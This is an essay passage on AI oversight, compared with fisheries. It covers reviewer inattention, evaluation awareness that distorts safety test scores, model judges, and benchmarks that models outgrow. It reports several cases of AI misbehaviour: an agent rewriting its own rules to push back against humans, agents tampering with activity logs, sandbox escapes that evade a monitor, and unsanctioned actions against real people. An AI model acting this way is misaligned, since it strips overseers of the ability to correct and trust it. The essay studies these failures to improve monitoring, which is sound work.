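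An approval rate can't distinguish such a user from an inattentive one. Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission requests, which might be about right if nearly all the requests are harmless. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything automatically. Mitchell and colleagues suggest monitoring how often users override an agent over time, and whether their review time falls while their approval rate stays constant. Falling review time is a useful warning, but it may also mean that reviewers have become more skilled. Other measurements would help to tell the two apart:

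| Measurement | Justified trust | Inattention |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests planted among real ones | Users keep catching them | Users catch fewer over time |
| Time spent on each request | Falls mainly for routine requests | Falls for dangerous requests too |
| Mistakes found in a later audit of approved work | Become rarer as checking declines | Stay as common or increase |
| A test in which the agent secretly becomes less reliable | Users soon check more | Users continue to approve |

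By these standards, Anthropic's experiment mostly shows inattention. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and the agent did not become safer between the first request and the fiftieth, though the low stakes may have made some of the carelessness rational. Figures from Anthropic's own staff look more like justified trust. Between August and December 2025, their average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But an agent can complete a task and leave a fault that nobody notices, so an audit of the finished work would be more convincing.

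Both can occur in the same person. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some deliberately skipped checks on unimportant work, while others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One recalled that discovering a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". It is unclear whether such renewed care lasts.

The decline during the experiment was also too quick to be shifting baseline syndrome. A tester who approved a dangerous command after fifty requests would probably still have called it dangerous if asked. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, people looked at the answers and judged them more harshly. The testers' standards may have stayed the same while their attention lapsed. Over months, though, inattentive approvals could help establish a new norm, because users who never object to an action may come to think agents are allowed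 to take it. No study has yet followed the same users long enough to find out whether this happens.

### Alarms that never get tired

Software can keep watching when people's attention lapses, and Anthropic's results support using it this way. In the same experiment, its automatic check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and did equally well however long the session had lasted. Anthropic began making the check the default in August 2026. Simon Willison, a software developer, agrees that the check is better than constantly asking for approval, but notes that 11 percent of the dangerous actions would still get through.

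Such a check relies on decisions people made in advance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as comparing a system's behaviour with benchmarks such as performance thresholds, legal standards or professional norms. A person must then understand when to intervene and have the power to do it. Anthropic's software returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, limits that Anthropic could have set differently. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but these reviews require attention, which its testers often lacked. People who see only a few requests may do better than those who have just clicked through fifty.

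A check's threshold determines how many false alarms it raises. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. If a check blocks 89 percent of the dangerous actions (89) and 1 percent of the harmless ones (999), about 92 percent of its alarms will be false. This matters little if the agent can find another way to do the task, as Claude usually can. But if a person has to examine each alarm, the check recreates the problem it was supposed to solve, and the person may ask for a higher threshold.

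To detect gradual drift, someone must also choose what the alarm compares. In the earlier example of 2-point steps, an alarm that compared each model with its predecessor would never sound, but one that compared each model with the first would. On the Dogger Bank, an alarm based on total landings would not have sounded in the 1860s.

People who agree that something is wrong may still not agree on a limit. In 1900, a parliamentary committee declared it "proved beyond doubt" that certain flatfish had seriously diminished, particularly in the North Sea. A bill that year would have banned landing undersized fish, and even the trawl fishermen supported it. According to Plumeridge and Roberts, the bill failed because nobody could determine what the minimum size should be.

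## Where is AI oversight worse placed than ecology?

An AI model can affect the evidence about itself. The commissioners who investigated the North Sea fisheries misread some of their figures, but the fish did not affect how they collected those figures. A model may recognise a test and behave differently, and a closely related model may grade it. Some AI agents can edit the instructions that describe how they should behave. Developers also replace models so quickly that tests become too easy before anyone has used them for long.

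### Tests that the model recognises

AI models get better at recognising tests, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near the level of American ones in a few months. Animals react to observers too, and a careful survey has to allow for fish that may flee from a diver. But cod can't work out what a survey is for, and they don't get better at recognising surveys from one year to the next.

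The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, published its latest findings on 2 December 2026. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs of one test, though it didn't necessarily behave differently in all of them. In Anthropic's audit, which used other scenarios, awareness of being evaluated affected a choice in 43 percent of transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether, or how much, this awareness improved or worsened the model's behaviour.

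Without that estimate, an old score and a new one may measure different things. Suppose *a* is the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, *b* is how often it misbehaves in those runs, and *c* is how often it misbehaves in the others. Its score on the test is then

*a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Suppose two models both misbehave in 10 percent of cases in real use and in tests they don't recognise (*c* = 10 percent). They differ only in that the older one recognises 10 percent of tests and the newer one recognises 90 percent.

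| Misbehaviour once the model recognises the test (*b*) | Older model's score | Newer model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| 15% | 10.5% | 14.5% |

The newer model looks much safer if awareness of being tested improves its behaviour, and more dangerous if that awareness worsens it. Rerunning the older model doesn't correct for this, because it will miss the signs of a test as often as before.

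Both effects seem to occur. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* describes a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which reasoning about being tested led a model to take fewer covert actions. In 2026, however, researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised a scenario as artificial, and that it acted unethically more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a test of skill.

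Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with their decisions in comparable real use at OpenAI. The tests were long tasks in which an agent ran into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its score, but telling it the purpose of the test did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the score in opposite directions. So if a newer model guesses the purpose of a test more accurately, its score may rise even if its behaviour in real use stays the same.

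A small experiment shows how much this could distort a comparison between generations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the first line of the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Without the line, Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57 percent of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34 percent, an improvement of 23 points. With the line, the rates were 53 and 7 percent, so the improvement doubled to 46 points. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line also mentioned what the benchmark measured, so the result doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the mere fact of a test made little difference.

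Even organisations with privileged access can disagree about why a newer model scores better. In the summer of 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network and left its internet access on. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether improved training or evaluation awareness explains this. It is also unclear which of the two explains the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent in Anthropic's sandbox test.

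A model may also be wrong about what is a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its human targets were part of the evaluation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It often attacked even in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. Good behaviour in a test the model has recognised is harder to interpret, and a series of steadily improving scores consists largely of good behaviour.

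The best correction for evaluation awareness is to compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists monitoring during deployment and simulated deployment alongside fixed tests. But a developer can observe real use only while people are using the model. To estimate the gap between tests and real use for a model that nobody has used since 2024, the developer would need to have kept enough of that year's traffic. Evaluation awareness therefore distorts comparisons with the distant past most, and overseers need those comparisons to detect slow drift.

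### Judges from the same family

Researchers could check the Yellow River gazetteers and the tree rings against each other because the rings formed independently of the written record. AI overseers often lack such an independent measure. People can't read every transcript, so developers have other models do much of the reviewing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls it typical for one frontier agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning.

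If a developer replaces the judge, scores can change even when the outputs don't. Suppose overreach appears in 5 percent of the first model's outputs and 8 percent of the newest model's. The old judge flags 60 percent of the outputs with overreach and 2 percent of the acceptable ones. The new judge is more lenient and flags 40 percent of the outputs with overreach and 1 percent of the acceptable ones.

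| | First model (5% overreach) | Newest model (8% overreach) |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 4.9% flagged | 6.6% flagged |
| New judge | 3.0% flagged | 4.1% flagged |

Either judge, used on both models, would show an increase. But a developer that compared the first model's recorded score with the new judge's score for the newest model would see a fall from 4.9 to 4.1 percent. With stored transcripts, the developer can avoid this mistake by using one judge to grade both models' outputs.

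The choice of judge matters more for some tasks than for others. Huang's model judges almost always agreed when they only had to classify decisions that other models had stated, but Zhang and colleagues' model judges often disagreed about compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec. Judging questions about values and autonomy is usually more like judging compliance than classifying stated decisions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, adds that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

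A model judge may still be better than a hurried person. When peralice skimmed the runs of Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations led peralice to suspect that the grader was faulty. Closer inspection showed that the grader was right and that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed the numbers in its code.

An AI judge trained on similar data and by similar methods to the model it grades may miss the same problems. If both drifted toward treating some kind of overreach as normal, the judge would still give the model good grades. A judge may also score answers higher when they resemble its own, a tendency known as self-preference.

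A judge's preference probably changes when the judge is replaced, so it wouldn't cancel out of comparisons over time as a constant preference would. Suppose every judge adds 0.3 points on a ten-point scale to answers in the style of its own generation, and the 2023 and 2026 models are equally good. A 2026 judge would score the 2026 model 0.3 points higher than the 2023 model, and a 2023 judge would score it 0.3 points lower. Having both judges grade both models would expose the problem. Judges from other companies would provide a further check, although models trained on much the same text may share some preferences.

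Even measurements of evaluation awareness can depend on a model judge. To produce the 43 percent figure for Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for examining the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. According to cheema, Anthropic counted transcripts that scored 6 or more toward the figure. If the judge had changed since Opus 5 came out in July, that change could account for some of the 11-point rise since then.

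### What a frozen judge can't follow

Keeping a judge model's weights, instructions and settings the same solves part of this problem, because the judge won't become more lenient as it sees more outputs, as a person might. The developer has to control the weights or choose a judge with published ones, because a model hosted by another company may be retired.

A frozen judge, however, may not understand what newer models do. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out their working. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. A judge designed to check written steps would have nothing to check when a model solves a problem this way. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the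 properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. An overseer relying on a monitor like this could record fewer violations over time because the monitor was missing more of them.

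Developers will therefore have to replace their judges eventually. At each replacement, they can have the old and new judges grade the same outputs and measure the difference, but each comparison adds some error. If the errors are random and typically 1 point, the total after nine replacements is typically 3 points (√9 × 1). If each new judge is half a point more lenient and the comparison is too small to detect this, the errors add up to 4.5 points in the same direction. These errors can build up because each judge is compared only with its predecessor. To limit this, a developer can have every new judge regrade a set of outputs that people graded at the beginning, and can bring back the first judge for cases it can still grade reliably.

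### An agent that edited its own instructions

*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) opens with the story of an AI agent on a platform called OpenClaw. A file named SOUL.md held the agent's personality, its limits and its rules for dealing with people, and the agent could edit it. The agent used git, a program that stores every version of a file, to compare the current text with earlier ones. The file had changed 14 times in 30 days. The human operator had made 2 of the changes and the agent had made the other 12.

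The edits that Jeong describes mostly made the agent more independent. It deleted "eager to please" from its description of itself because it found the phrase "undignifying". It also gave itself the right to push back against human instructions and rewrote its rules on compliance. The agent said it did not know whether this was "growth or drift".

A specification should give overseers a standard that doesn't depend on the model, but here the model was writing it. An auditor who compared the agent's behaviour on day 30 with that day's file might have found perfect compliance. Each edit could also have influenced the next if the agent read the new text before deciding what else to change. Anthropic consults its Claude models about revisions to their constitution, but people decide what goes into it.

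Freezing the model would not have helped because, as Jeong points out, its weights never changed. The drift was in the text. An exact record of the text existed, and a single command was enough to reveal its whole history. Jeong calls the case "undetected identity mutation", so the comparison seems to have been a surprise.

The story is weak evidence that any of this happened as told. Jeong gives no source for it and doesn't name the agent or its operator, so readers can't inspect the file. Another story in the same introduction is about a social platform where AI agents post about identity drift, and the first story may have begun as such a post. If so, the agent may have invented some of the details, or a person may have prompted it to write something striking. The word "undetected" also doesn't show how much the operator knew. The story is best read as an example of what an agent with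 permission to edit its instructions could do, not as evidence of how often agents do it.

The idea that operators lose track has somewhat better support. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) reviewed research and interviewed 14 specialists in AI and in intelligence work. They concluded that as agents prove useful, operators review their output less critically, lose track of the agents' accumulated actions, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. They recommend monitoring how people respond to an agent as well as what the agent does. Their evidence is mostly expert judgement, and they acknowledge that nobody has validated their methods against a real case of lost control.

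Oversight records may be at risk from the AI agents they describe, whereas in fishing only people can falsify a logbook. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI said some of its agents had tried to tamper with logs of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents' reasoning remained readable in these cases, and METR found no evidence that any model had successfully falsified its reasoning. The obvious precaution is to keep the logs and the original instructions somewhere the agent can read but not write, and to compare each new version with both the original and the previous one.

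### Tests that models outgrow

Historians could compare halibut catches from 1840 and 2009 because a tonne was the same amount of fish in both years. Tests of AI ability rarely stay useful for even two years. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is one of the few measures that analysts have tried to extend across many generations of models, and METR has had trouble keeping its tasks hard enough.

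METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, but according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models had already nearly outgrown the new set. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) noted that none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours and that estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) explained that by April, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, so the test could no longer put a clear upper limit on its ability. In August, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published results from new, longer tasks in November.

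In that update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. If that pace continues, the number of months before models outgrow a test is roughly

3.6 × log₂(longest task / current time horizon)

A test with tasks ten times as long as the current time horizon would stay useful for about a year, whereas ecologists who started counting birds in the 1970s could keep using the same method for decades.

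Longer tasks are expensive because METR needs people to do them too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the time to write the tasks. Yet 32 hours is only slightly above the horizon that Kinniment and colleagues report. Models can't yet do much of this work. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations AI models designed for them useful, though the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

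When a test changes, an analyst has to connect the new results to the old ones through models of intermediate ability, because the first models will fail nearly all the new tasks and the latest will pass nearly all the old ones. A common unit, such as the time a task takes people, doesn't fully solve this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so someone who saw only that both were tenfold increases would misjudge how much the models had improved.

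The overall trend is more robust than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one bias, which would arise if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

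Outgrown tests are mainly a problem for measuring ability. A test of whether a model deletes files without permission doesn't become useless because models get cleverer, though they may more easily recognise that it is a test. Developers can still use the same questions to track traits such as sycophancy or overreach over a long period, if they choose to.

### The people who remember

Rapid turnover has one advantage over the slow decline of a fishery, in that many people who worked with the first chatbots are still in the field. Nobody who saw the Dogger Bank in 1840 was alive to advise its planners in 2012. Someone who began testing language models with GPT-2 in 2019 has been doing so for only seven years. Brian Goodrich, Nikola Jurkovic and Beth Barnes contributed to both METR's first paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), and the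 November 2026 update.

If a fifth of a team leaves every year, 80 percent of the people who tested a model will still be there a year later, after perhaps half a dozen releases. About half will remain after three years, and 11 percent after ten. Generational amnesia should therefore be a smaller danger in AI than in fisheries for now, and a team can reduce it further by asking people, before they leave, to write down what surprised them about each model. Personal amnesia remains a risk, and experience doesn't keep people's standards fixed. On Chatbot Arena, regular users' verdicts on unchanged models shifted from month to month, as newcomers' did.
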